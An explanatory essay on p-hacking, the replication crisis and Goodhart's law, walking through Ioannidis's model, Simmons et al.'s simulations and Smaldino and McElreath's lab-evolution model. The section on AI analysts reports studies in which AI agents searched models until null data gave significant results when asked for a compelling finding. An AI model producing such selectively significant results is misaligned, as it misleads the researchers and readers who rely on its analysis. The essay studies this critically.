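# P-hacking and the replication crisis as cases of Goodhart's law

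## What significance tests and publication counts are meant to measure

The replication crisis is the discovery, over roughly the past two decades, that many published findings in psychology, medicine and other sciences fail when researchers test them again with new data. At the time, universities and funding bodies judged scientists largely by how much they published, and journals preferred results that had passed a statistical test, so scientists' careers depended on producing such results.

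Much of the blame for the replication crisis has fallen on p-hacking. A researcher who p-hacks, knowingly or not, tries different ways of collecting, analysing or reporting data until a result passes the significance test, and then reports only that result. People use significance tests as a measurable proxy for whether a claim is true, and publication counts as a proxy for whether a scientist is any good. Goodhart's law holds that a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure, and p-hacking looks like a clear case. But judging how much damage the targeting does requires knowing how good the measure was before it became a target, and it was worse than most people assume.

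### The p-value and the .05 threshold

Suppose someone flips a coin 100 times to find out whether it is fair, and gets 61 heads. A fair coin would give a count at least that far from 50, in either direction, about 3.5% of the time. That figure is the p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect. By convention, most fields call a result significant when its p-value is below .05, the significance threshold. So 61 heads is significant, but 60 heads, with a p-value of about .057, is not.

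Such a test can go wrong in two ways. It can give a significant result when there is no effect. The share of tests of false hypotheses that do this is the false-positive rate, or alpha, which is 5% when researchers use the .05 threshold honestly. A test can also miss an effect that exists, and its power is the probability that it detects one. If the coin really lands heads 60% of the time, 100 flips will give a significant result only about 46% of the time, and 200 flips about 79% of the time.

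People often misread a p-value of .035 as a 3.5% chance that the coin is fair. The calculation assumes a fair coin, so it cannot also give the probability that the coin is fair. That probability also depends on where the coin came from. 61 heads is most likely a fluke if the coin came from a bank, where practically every coin is fair, but probably not if it came from a magician's pocket. In research, the equivalent of the coin's origin is the base rate, b, the share of tested hypotheses that are true. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *p values and statistical practice 2* (2015), calls the formal definition of the p-value "mathematically correct but typically irrelevant to research goals", and thinks this is why the wrong readings are so popular.

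### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and four ways to fail

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that any pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its familiar wording in a 1997 essay on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The psychologist Donald Campbell made a related claim, now called Campbell's law, that the more a society uses an indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. Unlike Goodhart's law, Campbell's includes the harm to the process. For example, a school that drills its pupils for one exam makes the exam less informative and its teaching worse.

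These statements are loose, and they cover several different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four:

- Regressional: anyone who selects on an imperfect proxy also selects for luck. The top-rated restaurant in a city usually serves a slightly worse meal than its rating suggests.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest people alive often have a medical condition that makes it hard to run.
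- Causal: someone acts on the proxy in a way that leaves the goal untouched. Cooling the thermometer does not bring down the fever.
- Adversarial: people with goals of their own exploit the proxy. A call centre that pays by the number of calls handled will find its staff hanging up on difficult customers.

A significance threshold has the regressional problem from the day a field adopts it. Real effects produce p-values below .05, but so do some flukes, and keeping only the results below that threshold keeps both.

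### A thousand hypotheses

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, worked out how many flukes to expect. The essay had collected almost 15,000 citations twenty years later, according to New Humanist's *Why are so many scientific studies impossible to replicate?*

Suppose a field tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true (b = 0.1). Its studies have a respectable power of 0.8 and use the .05 threshold.

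| | Significant | Not significant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis true | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Hypothesis false | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Researchers in this field report 125 significant results, of which 80 are true. The share of significant results that are true, called the positive predictive value (PPV), is therefore 80/125, or 64%. More than a third of the results are false even though nobody cheated or was careless. Many researchers expect only 5% to be false, because they confuse alpha with the error rate among significant results.

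Ioannidis uses pre-study odds instead of the base rate: R = b/(1 − b), the number of true hypotheses for each false one. In the example R is 1/9. He writes β for the probability of missing a real effect, so the power is 1 − β. For each false hypothesis that the field tests, it tests R true ones, of which (1 − β)R come out significant, while the false one comes out significant with probability α. Dividing the true positives by all the positives gives

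PPV = (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

With the example's numbers this is 0.089/0.139, or 64% again. It also follows that a significant result is more likely true than false only when (1 − β)R is larger than α.

If the same field runs small studies with a power of 0.2, it finds 20 true effects and still produces 45 false ones, so the PPV drops to 31%. The base rate matters even more. Tabarrok (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings are False*, a blog post explaining Ioannidis's essay, assumed 200 true hypotheses per 1,000, which would give a PPV of 80% with a power of 0.8 and the same threshold. Ioannidis gives the example of a search through 100,000 gene variants for the ten or so that affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power, such a study finds six real variants and about 5,000 false ones. A significant result makes a variant twelve times more likely to be real than before, but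 the probability is still only 0.12%.

So a low PPV is not evidence of bad behaviour. *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) argues, against Ioannidis, that most findings in exploratory research can be false even if everyone's design and practice are sound, and that the remedy is to treat findings as candidates and run validation studies. In the example field, retesting the 125 findings with the same power and threshold would leave about 64 true ones and two false ones, raising the PPV to about 97%.

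### Bias, interests and crowded fields

Ioannidis then added a term for everything that produces significant results where an honest analysis would not have. He calls it bias and writes it u: the proportion of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as findings anyway. It applies to true and false hypotheses alike, and the formula becomes

PPV = ([1 − β]R + uβR) / (R + α − βR + u − uα + uβR)

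Set u at 0.3 in the example field. Of the 20 true hypotheses that the tests missed, six now turn into findings, which does no harm to the PPV. But so do 30% of the 855 false hypotheses that the tests had correctly rejected, which adds about 256 false findings to the original 45. The field now announces nearly 388 findings, of which 86 are true, and the PPV is about 22%. Cook (2010), in *Notes on a paper of Ioannidis*, supplied the proof that more bias always means a lower PPV as long as power exceeds alpha. (Readers who go back to the essay should know that Ioannidis (2022), in *Correction*, restored a missing pair of parentheses in the table behind this formula.)

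In the gene search, a bias of only 10% cuts the probability that a significant variant is real from 0.12% to 0.044%. Ioannidis also describes the extreme case of a field with no real effects to find. If no nutrient affects the risk of some tumour, but the literature links 60 nutrients to it, the size of the published effects measures only the bias in the research.

Several of his corollaries concern what makes u large. One is that the more freedom researchers have in designs, definitions, outcomes and analyses (their "researcher degrees of freedom"), the more negative results they can turn into positive ones. He expected more findings to be true where everyone agrees on the outcome, such as death, than where researchers devise their own rating scales. He also expected u to be larger in fields whose methods are still experimental and whose members report only their best results, and his example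 in 2005 was artificial intelligence.

Another corollary is that financial conflicts of interest raise bias, u, as does commitment to a theory or to one's own earlier findings. Ioannidis adds that researchers may run many university studies only to qualify for promotion or tenure. If researchers must publish to advance their careers and must get p-values below .05 to publish, then rewarding publication counts can bias significance tests, because whoever analyses the data has a stake in the result.

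The most disputed corollary holds that findings become less credible as more teams chase them. If n teams test the same hypotheses without bias, at least one of them gets a significant result with probability 1 − βⁿ for a true hypothesis and 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ for a false one, so that

PPV = R(1 − βⁿ) / (R + 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ − Rβⁿ)

With ten teams in the example field, nearly all of the 100 true hypotheses have at least one significant result, but so do about 361 of the 900 false ones. The PPV is 22%, about as low as with 30% bias.

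In *Assessing the unreliability of the medical literature* (2007), Goodman and Greenland objected that the 22% figure is how much a reader should believe after hearing only that one or more of ten studies came out positive, not the PPV of a study. Their algebra is right. If every team publishes its significant results, true hypotheses produce 800 of them and false ones 450, so the PPV is still 64%. Ioannidis replied that fields with many secretive, competing teams may highlight their positive results selectively. In *PLOS interview with John Ioannidis* (2014), he said that people had misunderstood the corollary, which holds when scientists work in silos. The right figure therefore depends on whether the other studies are published. If they are not, and each question gets one positive paper, the finding has a 22% chance of being true. If all ten are published, readers can see that typically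 eight teams found a true effect and none or one found a false one, which is much more informative than a single study.

### What Ioannidis proved and what he assumed

"It can be proven that most claimed research findings are false," Ioannidis wrote. His proof derives the positive predictive value (PPV), the proportion of claimed findings that are true, from given values for the power, significance threshold (alpha), base rate and bias. Goodman and Greenland use the same algebra. The claim that "most" findings are false depends on the actual values of the base rate and the bias, which Ioannidis estimated himself. The table below shows how much the PPV varies at a power of 0.8 and an alpha of .05.

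| Base rate | No bias | u = 0.1 | u = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 64% | 39% | 22% |
| 20% | 80% | 59% | 39% |
| 50% | 94% | 85% | 72% |

Someone who believes that half of all tested hypotheses are true can accept that research contains a great deal of bias and still trust most findings, but if they believe that only one in ten is true, even 10% bias would be too much.

Goodman and Greenland focused on the bias values. A bias (u) of 0.3 raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 34%. In a study with 80% power, a significant result multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by 16 without bias, but by only 2.6 with a bias of 0.3 (statisticians call this multiplier the Bayes factor). Ioannidis assumed that much bias for a well-powered exploratory study in epidemiology with pre-study odds of 1 to 10. This assumption alone lowers the PPV from 62% to 20%, which changes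 the finding from probably true to probably false.

They also doubted that a single bias term, u, can represent such different practices. Suppose a trial of a heart drug finds no significant effect on deaths (p = .20) but a strong one on heart function (p = .001). The investigators might emphasize heart function while reporting both results, omit the result on deaths, or manipulate the data until the drug appears to save lives. All three count as bias in Ioannidis's definition, but only the last creates false evidence for the paper's claim, and it is probably by far the rarest.

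They also object that the model treats p = .0001 and p = .04 alike, as "significant". By their calculation, for a test with 80% power, a p-value of exactly .05 multiplies the odds that a finding is true by just 2.7, while a p-value of .001 multiplies them by 99. In the example field, where the odds start at 1 to 9, the first result has a 23% chance of being true and the second a 92% chance. Results that barely pass are therefore weaker evidence than the PPV formula implies, and very strong results are much better evidence. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, a letter to the journal that had printed the essay, Goodman and Greenland (2007) called the proof somewhat circular because the only study types that end up with more than a 50% chance of being true are the ones to which Ioannidis had assigned a prior probability of 50% or more.

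Ioannidis (2007) replied that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between .01 and .05, so it was fair to treat them as modest evidence. He added that PPV is probably below 50% for most small or non-randomized research, even without bias. He also noted that as both kinds of statistical error shrink to zero, PPV approaches R/(R + u), where R is the pre-study odds and u is the bias. PPV can therefore exceed 50% only if the bias is smaller than the pre-study odds. In the example field with 30% bias, perfect tests on unlimited samples would still give a PPV of only 27%.

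The two sides' real disagreement is over this limit. Ioannidis treats it as a warning that larger samples cannot make up for bias. Goodman and Greenland consider it a defect, because it means that no result could ever convince anyone of an unlikely hypothesis. Who is right probably depends on the kind of bias. The limit seems about right for a badly confounded study, since a bigger sample only makes the wrong answer more precise. It looks too pessimistic for p-hacking, because lowering a p-value from .08 to .04 is much easier than lowering it to .0001.

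In *Let's stop talking about published research findings being true or false* (2017), Gelman rejects the true-or-false framing because statistical claims are only loosely linked to scientific hypotheses. In research on the sex ratios of babies, for example, the claim could be merely that the ratio is not identical in every group, which is almost certainly true and of no interest. If nearly every effect differs from zero by some tiny amount, the base rate is close to 100%, PPV is not very informative, and the useful question is how far off the published effect sizes are.

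### Estimates from published p-values

Jager and Leek (2013), in *An estimate of the science-wise false discovery rate*, tried to replace the assumed inputs with data. They used a program to search the abstracts of all 77,430 papers published between 2000 and 2010 in four leading medical journals and one epidemiology journal, and found 5,322 p-values. When there is no effect and the analysis is honest, every p-value is equally likely, so the significant p-values from false hypotheses should spread evenly between 0 and .05. Real effects produce p-values that cluster near zero. Jager and Leek fitted a mixture of these two distributions and estimated from the size of the even part that 14% of significant results are false, which is a PPV of 86%. The estimates for individual journals ranged from 11% to 19% false.

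The method depends heavily on honest analysis. If a researcher runs 20 tests of effects that don't exist and reports the smallest p-value, that p-value also tends towards zero and looks like a real effect. Jager and Leek simulated this and found that their method then underestimates the false share, though they regarded the scenario as extreme. It may be less extreme than they thought, given a count by two of the critics, Benjamini and Hechtlinger, which Card and Srivastava (2014) relay in *Summary and discussion of "Why Most Published Research Findings Are False"*. A typical paper in the sample had about 24 p-values in its full text and two in its abstract, and in 76% of papers the abstract included the smallest one. Card and Srivastava list three other problems. First, just over half of the studies were randomized trials or systematic reviews, which are the most reliable kinds and make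 up a much smaller part of the literature as a whole. Second, including the p-values reported at the .05 line raises the estimate from 14% to 21%. Third, when another group of critics tried the method on hypotheses they knew to be false, it drastically underestimated the errors. Leek (2013), in *Is most science false?*, thought it "pretty unlikely" that most published research is false, and added that the answer probably varies with the field, the journal and what one means by false.

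Schimmack and Bartoš (2023), in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, repaired some of this. They used only clinical trials, took one p-value per abstract, and estimated the largest share of false findings that the data allow. For that maximum they needed only the discovery rate, the percentage of all tests that come out significant:

maximum false share = (1/discovery rate − 1) × α/(1 − α)

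In the example field, the discovery rate is 125 in 1,000, or 12.5%, and the formula gives a maximum false share of 37%, just above the true 36%. For the trials, Schimmack and Bartoš estimated a discovery rate of 30% and a maximum false share of 13%, with a 95% interval from 8% to 21%. The discovery rate has to be estimated because nobody sees the unpublished tests. *Sensitivity Analysis for False Discovery Rate Estimation with Published p-Values* (2026) notes that every estimator of this kind must assume a model of how results are selected for publication, and may be wrong if that model is wrong.

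These estimates contradict Ioannidis less than the titles suggest. He had put the PPV of a well-run, adequately powered trial at about 85%, meaning that about 15% of positive findings from such trials would be false. Both estimates come from journals that publish many trials of this kind. His claim about "most" findings rests on the small, exploratory and observational studies that make up much of the rest of the literature, and Schimmack and Bartoš warn against extending their figure to other journals or disciplines. Even in the top journals, they found heavy selection for significant results. In the abstracts, 69.7% of results were significant, while they estimate that 30% of all the tests researchers ran were significant.

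## How p-hacking produces significant results without a real effect

The bias term in Ioannidis's formula, u, has to be assumed. It doesn't explain how a researcher with real data and standard tests turns a null result into a finding, or how often that happens. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) answered both questions, starting with an experiment that gave significant evidence for an impossible effect.

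### The song that made students younger

For their 2011 paper "False-Positive Psychology", Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn had 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or "Kalimba", an instrumental track that came free with Windows 7. The students then gave their date of birth and their father's age. After an adjustment for father's age, the Beatles listeners were 20.1 years old on average and the others 21.5 (p = .040). Because the songs were assigned at random, the usual interpretation would be that hearing the Beatles song made students 1.4 years younger, which is impossible.

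Everything in that report was true, but Simmons and colleagues had left parts out, which they restored when they printed it again later in the paper. They had tested 34 students, not 20, and had dropped a third group who listened to "Hot Potato" by the Wiggles, a children's band. They had checked the results after every ten or so participants, with no plan for when to stop. They had also asked the students many other questions, including how old they felt, their mother's age, their politics, the square root of 100 and which of four Canadian quarterbacks had won an award. If adjusting for father's age had not produced a significant result, they could have tried many of these answers as an outcome or a control variable instead. Without that adjustment, the difference shrank to 0.9 years and the p-value rose to .33.

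### Four choices and a 61% false-positive rate

These open choices are the researcher degrees of freedom that Ioannidis worried about. To measure how they change the false-positive rate, Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments using random numbers, with 20 observations per group and no true effect. They generated 15,000 samples for each scenario and counted how often at least one of the available analyses gave a p-value below .05.

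| What the researcher may do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Run one planned test | 5% |
| A: use either of two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| B: add 10 participants per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| C: control for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| D: run three conditions and drop one, or keep all three | 12.6% |
| A and B | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% |
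| All four | 60.7% |

Every extra analysis adds another chance of a false positive. Three independent tests would give at least one false positive 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). The three tests in scenario A are not independent, because the two outcomes are correlated, so the rate is only 9.5%. But a researcher can combine each outcome measure with each sample size, each way of handling gender and each set of conditions, which makes dozens of possible analyses of one small experiment.

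Repeatedly adding participants and retesting can produce many false positives, although it looks like the most innocent of the four practices and many of the authors' colleagues thought its effect was trivial. One extra test does little harm. But when there is no real effect, a researcher who starts with 10 people per group, then adds one to each group and tests again, up to a limit of 50, gets a significant result 22% of the time. The p-value rises and falls as data come in, and the researcher stops the first time it falls below .05, so never sees whether it would rise again. The researcher can test up to 41 times, but the tests share most of their data, which keeps the rate at 22% instead of the 88% that independent tests would give. With no limit on the sample size, the researcher would eventually get a significant result every time.

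If 60.7% replaces alpha in the field that tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, the 900 false hypotheses produce 546 significant results instead of 45. If the tests still detect 80 of the true ones, the PPV falls from 64% to 13%. If the extra flexibility makes all 100 true hypotheses significant, the PPV is 15%. All of these findings still have p-values below .05, but a significant result barely raises the probability that a hypothesis is true above the initial 10%. When 80 true hypotheses are detected, a significant result multiplies the odds by about 1.3, compared with 16 without p-hacking.

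A stricter threshold helps less than one might hope. With all four choices open, 21.5% of the simulated experiments reached p < .01.

The 60.7% figure assumes a researcher who uses all four choices whenever necessary, so it is not an estimate of how scientists behave. Simmons and colleagues thought it might still be too low for some real studies, because these can have more than two outcomes and more than one control variable, and researchers can also exclude participants.

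### Why p-hacking needs no bad intent

Many psychologists admit to doing some of this. *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking* (2020) cites a survey sent to 5,964 psychologists at major US universities. Among respondents, 63% admitted to leaving out some outcomes, 56% to looking at the results before deciding whether to collect more data, and 38% to checking how excluding data would change the results before deciding whether to exclude it. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018), looking back on an earlier paper of theirs, wrote that they had done it too. They said everyone knew the practice was wrong, but only "wrong the way it is wrong to jaywalk". They decided to write the earlier paper when their simulations suggested that the practice was much more serious than that.

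P-hacking feels harmless because the individual choices are defensible. Simmons and colleagues reviewed about 30 articles from one leading journal to see how psychologists handled reaction times that were too fast or too slow to be genuine. Some discarded responses faster than 100 milliseconds, while others used 150, 200 or 300. The cutoff for "too slow" ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. A researcher who hopes for an effect, and sees it with one cutoff but not another, can easily come to believe that the first cutoff was right all along.

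Even when a researcher runs only one analysis, the false-positive rate rises if the data influenced the choice of test. Gelman and Eric Loken called this the "garden of forking paths". The researcher looks at the data and runs the one analysis that seems natural, but a different one would have seemed natural if the data had come out differently.

Analysts can also disagree widely even when they have little to gain. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, discuss a project in which 29 research teams analysed the same dataset to answer the same question. The teams' estimates ranged from an odds ratio of 0.89, a slight negative effect, to 2.93, a large positive one, and neither expertise nor prior beliefs explained the spread. If journals published only the most striking of the 29 estimates, the effect would appear well established.

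Some people dispute that hiding the failed analyses is the problem. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) considers a researcher who runs 20 tests of whether jelly beans cause acne, gets one significant result and doesn't mention the other 19. If a null result is only an absence of evidence, the omission may not bias the conclusion much, and hiding significant results that point the other way would be worse. This seems right for very weak tests. But if jelly beans did cause acne and each test had a power of 0.8, about 16 of the 20 should have been significant, so a reader who learned of the 19 failures would rightly drop the idea.

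Simmons and colleagues proposed that authors disclose all their measures, conditions, exclusions and stopping rules, and collect at least 20 observations per group. The sample-size rule then became a small example of Goodhart's law. They checked 23 articles that cited them on disclosure and found that the most common kind of citation mentioned only the 20-per-group rule. Many of these studies had barely more than 20 observations per group. Only four articles claimed to have followed all the disclosure rules. Simmons and colleagues now call 20 "a comically low threshold", too small to show reliably that men weigh more than women.

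### AI analysts with opposite beliefs

P-hacking is hard to observe because scientists rarely record the analyses they abandon. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had AI agents do the analysis and logged every step. They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same survey data and asked whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. The instructions gave half the agents a short statement of pro-immigration belief and the other half an anti-immigration one. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and did not tell any agent to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted models in batches of ten, looked at the results after each batch, and chose one model to report after fitting 100.

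In the first round the two camps got nearly identical results. The gap between them grew each round as they explored different models, and grew again when each agent picked its final model. Two agents found essentially the same negative association between immigration and welfare support, but the anti-immigration agent treated it as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to other differences between countries and added controls. Pro-immigration agents also relied more on data on how many immigrants arrive, which tended to give positive results, and less on data on how many already live in a country, which tended to give negative ones.

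The final gap was 72% as large as the gap between pro- and anti-immigration researchers among 42 human teams who had analyzed the same data. A smaller gap remained even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any connection between immigration and welfare attitudes. Across this question and three others, 86% of the reports passed an AI review for major errors, and a majority of expert reviewers passed 31 of a sample of 40. Peer review of the finished report would therefore catch little of this. Each run cost about $1.68 and took 15 minutes.

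But the effect of beliefs may not hold for newer models. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) reproduced the gap with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but found that it vanished with two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes a similar result by Asher and colleagues, who had two coding agents reanalyse four political science datasets with little or no effect. The agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary instructions, and the agents refused direct requests for significant results as misconduct. They searched for significance only when the request presented the search as a way of reporting uncertainty.

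The newer models p-hack when the task rewards it. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of a job programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 98% of the trials, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%. The tests themselves were sound. The researchers took analyses that GPT-6-Luna had chosen in a related experiment and ran them on fresh data without an effect. Between 4% and 6% came out significant, about what a valid test should give.

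The behaviour varies with the setting, though. On data from a well-known study of minimum wages, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to pick the most significant result even though it was asked for the most statistically compelling one. Overall, the agents' assigned opinions seem to matter less than what they are asked to deliver, and a request for a compelling finding is close to what journals ask of scientists.

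### How often published findings replicate

If p-hacking is common, many published findings should fail when someone repeats the study with a fixed plan. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, published replications of 100 psychology studies. Nearly all of the originals had been significant, but only 36% of the replications were.

The broadest replication test so far covers six fields, from economics to education. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues (2026) retested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They got a significant result in the same direction as the original for 151 claims, or 55.1%. The rate was 49.3% when each paper was counted once. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

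The success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest comes from asking whether the original effect lies within the replication's margin of error. The highest comes from pooling the old and new data, which is generous because the pooled data include the result in doubt.

Some of the failed replications probably missed real effects. The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect effects as large as the original papers reported. But with the median replication sample of 545, a study would detect a true correlation of 0.10 only about 65% of the time.

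### Could a low base rate explain the failures?

The philosopher Alexander Bird has argued that a field can have a replication crisis without any p-hacking if most of the hypotheses it tests are false.

If the earlier field with 100 true hypotheses in 1,000 keeps its false-positive rate at 5%, as it would without p-hacking, but its power falls to 0.5, it gets 50 true positives and 45 false ones, for a PPV of 53%. A replication project that never missed a real effect would confirm the 50 true findings and, by luck, about one of the false ones, for a success rate of 54%. That is close to the rates Tyner and colleagues found, which were 55% for claims and 49% for papers.

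The same honest field can also explain why effects shrink in replications. At a power of 0.5, a study of a real effect reaches significance only if its estimate happens to exceed the true effect. The significant estimates are therefore too large, by about 40% on average, and the published effects of the 45 false hypotheses are due entirely to chance. If all the studies are the same size, the replications should find about 40% of the average published effect, which matches the fall from 0.25 to 0.10.

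Publishing only significant results would inflate published effects even if every scientist ran exactly one planned test. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, which comes from selecting on a noisy measure. Flexible analysis inflates effects separately, because the researcher changes the p-value without changing whether the hypothesis is true. Publishing every result would remove the inflation caused by selection, but the p-hacked results would remain.

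Replication rates alone aren't enough to distinguish a p-hacked field from an honest one. Suppose a field tests 1,000 hypotheses, 30% of which are true, with a power of 0.5, and p-hacking has raised its false-positive rate to 20%. It gets 150 true positives and 140 false ones, so 52% of its positive results are true (its PPV), which is practically the same as in Bird's honest field.

Null results offer a better test. The honest field produces 905 null results for its 95 significant ones, and a great many of them would have to go unpublished, because journals print very few. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, examined about 100,000 political science articles and found that fewer than 2% of those using statistics reported only null findings in their abstracts.

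Researchers do leave many null results unreported. *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking* cites a study of selective reporting in which scientists never wrote up 64.6% of studies with null results, compared with 4.4% of those with strongly significant ones. At those rates, the honest field would still write up about 320 null results and only 91 significant ones. To account for the missing null results, journals would have to reject almost all of the 320. That is possible, but it seems at least as likely that many of the missing null results were published as significant ones.

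### Traces of p-hacking in published p-values

An excess of p-values just below .05 is more direct evidence of p-hacking. Jager and Leek's method relied on the fact that, without p-hacking, p-values are spread evenly when there is no effect and cluster near zero when there is one. No mixture of these two distributions can produce an excess just below .05, whatever proportion of the tested effects are real. If a journal rejects every result above .05, the number of published p-values drops sharply at that point, but this doesn't add any just below it.

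*P-values* (2016) notes reports of considerably more results just under .05 than just above it, and more than expected from the numbers in other ranges. But *Screening p-Hackers* (2021) cites work by Imai and colleagues that found evidence against p-hacking in experimental economics. AI agents can also produce a pile-up. When Gunsilius and colleagues had GPT-6-Luna analyse thousands of random subsamples of the minimum-wage data, its p-values bunched just below .05, mainly because it searched through different statistical models.

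Megan Head and colleagues searched for this pattern across many sciences in 2015 and concluded that p-hacking is widespread but that its effect is probably weak compared with the real effects under study. This is reassuring for conclusions that rest on many studies, but less so for any single surprising result. Their method misses some p-hacking, because bunching appears when researchers stop as soon as they get below .05. Researchers who report the best of many analyses often get p-values well below .05. In the 2011 simulation, more than a third of the successful p-hackers got under .01.

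Miao and colleagues looked for this second kind among the 42 human teams by comparing their estimates with 4,392 AI-agent analyses that had passed review for major errors. Of the teams' significant results, 40% were among the most extreme 5% of estimates the data could defensibly support, compared with 17% of the agents' significant results. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that this comparison depends on the agents' beliefs, since a different mix of beliefs would move the extremes. Still, the teams' significant results were disproportionately extreme even though the teams knew that others were analysing the same data.

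## How rewarding publication spreads poor methods without cheating

P-hacking doesn't require bad intent, but it does require a researcher who prefers one result to another. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, argued that methods can get worse even when researchers have no such preference. Some ways of doing research yield more papers than others. Labs that publish more win more grants and train more students, who go on to run their own labs the same way. Methods that yield more papers therefore spread whether or not their results are true, even if no one chooses them in order to publish more.

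The argument depends on publications mattering for careers, and they seem to matter more than they used to. The evolutionary biologists whom the French research agency CNRS hired in 2005 had 12.5 papers on average, while those it hired in 2013 had 22.

### Sixty years of small studies

If selection favours bad methods, those methods should persist despite criticism. Low statistical power is a good test case, because the psychologist Jacob Cohen criticised it in a widely cited article in 1962. Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect (a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation) was 0.24 and did not trend upward.

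In a simple comparison of two groups, a power of 0.24 requires about 80 people per group, while a power of 0.8 requires nearly 400. Suppose a lab can recruit 800 people a year, and one in ten of its hypotheses is true. If it puts them all in one large study, it can expect 0.125 significant results a year, 36% of them false. If it runs five small studies instead, it can expect 0.345, nearly three times as many, but 65% of them will be false.

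Low statistical power could also persist because researchers misunderstand statistics or cannot afford larger samples. Smaldino and McElreath accepted that the evidence could not establish the cause, and built a model to test whether selection alone could keep power low.

### A model in which every lab is honest

The model has 100 labs. Each lab has a power, W, which here covers everything the lab does to find an effect, including flexible analysis, so it can be high even if samples are small. Each lab also has a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100. Effort slows a lab down, so that in each time step it starts a new study with probability

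h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀(e)

In return, effort lowers the false-positive rate:

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

In the model, labs publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. After each step, the oldest lab in a random sample of ten closes. The model then draws another ten, and the one with the highest payoff founds a new lab that inherits its methods, with occasional small random changes. In the version without replication, a lab's payoff is the number of papers it publishes. No lab cheats or changes its own methods.

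With a base rate of 0.1 and a power of 0.8, a careful lab and a careless one compare as follows.

| | Careful (e = 75) | Careless (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Studies per step | 0.625 | 1 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 67% |
| Papers per step | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| True findings per step | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Share of papers that are false | 36% | 88% |

The careless lab publishes almost nine times as much as the careful one because it runs 1.6 times as many studies and each study is 5.4 times as likely to end in a paper. It also publishes more true findings, because effort in this model does not help a lab detect real effects, so a university that could count only the true papers would still prefer the careless lab.

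Smaldino and McElreath started all the labs at an effort of 75 and a power of 0.8, and ran the model for a million steps. When they held effort fixed and let power evolve, power and the false-positive rate both rose to 100%, so labs confirmed every hypothesis they tested. This outcome is unrealistic because institutions can check at least some aspects of power. Smaldino and McElreath then held power at 0.8 and let effort evolve. Effort fell, and false findings came to dominate the literature.

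### Why replication did not stop the decline

Smaldino and McElreath next let labs replicate published findings, under rules that should have favoured careful work. Journals published every replication, and each was worth half as much as a new finding. A lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the paper had earned.

The share of studies that were replications evolved from 1% to about 8%, but effort still collapsed. A replication is always worth half a paper. A careful new study is worth an eighth of a paper on average, but a careless one is worth 0.68, so new work becomes more rewarding than replication once effort has fallen far enough. Forcing labs to devote up to half their studies to replication slowed the decline in effort but didn't stop it.

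To find out why, Smaldino and McElreath built a simpler version of their model with no evolution, in which half the labs had an effort of 75 and half an effort of 15. With enough replication, the careful labs did better on average, but the highest payoffs went to careless labs that were lucky enough to escape a failed replication. When selection favours the top performer in each sample, average payoffs have little effect on which methods spread.

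The penalty of 100 was also a weaker threat than it seems. Even when half of all studies are replications, 100 labs run at most 50 replications per step, or 5,000 over a typical lab's life of 100 steps. Labs choose which papers to retest at random from a literature of up to a million. At that size, a given paper has at most a 0.5% chance of being retested during its lab's lifetime, so the penalty takes away, on average, no more than half of what the paper earned.

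Replications also become less informative as methods decline, because the labs whose methods are declining also carry out the replications. If every other lab is careless, a replication of a false finding wrongly confirms it two times out of three. Replications would then refute 32% of a careless lab's papers and 25% of a careful lab's, which gives labs only a weak incentive to be careful.

### How much depends on the assumptions

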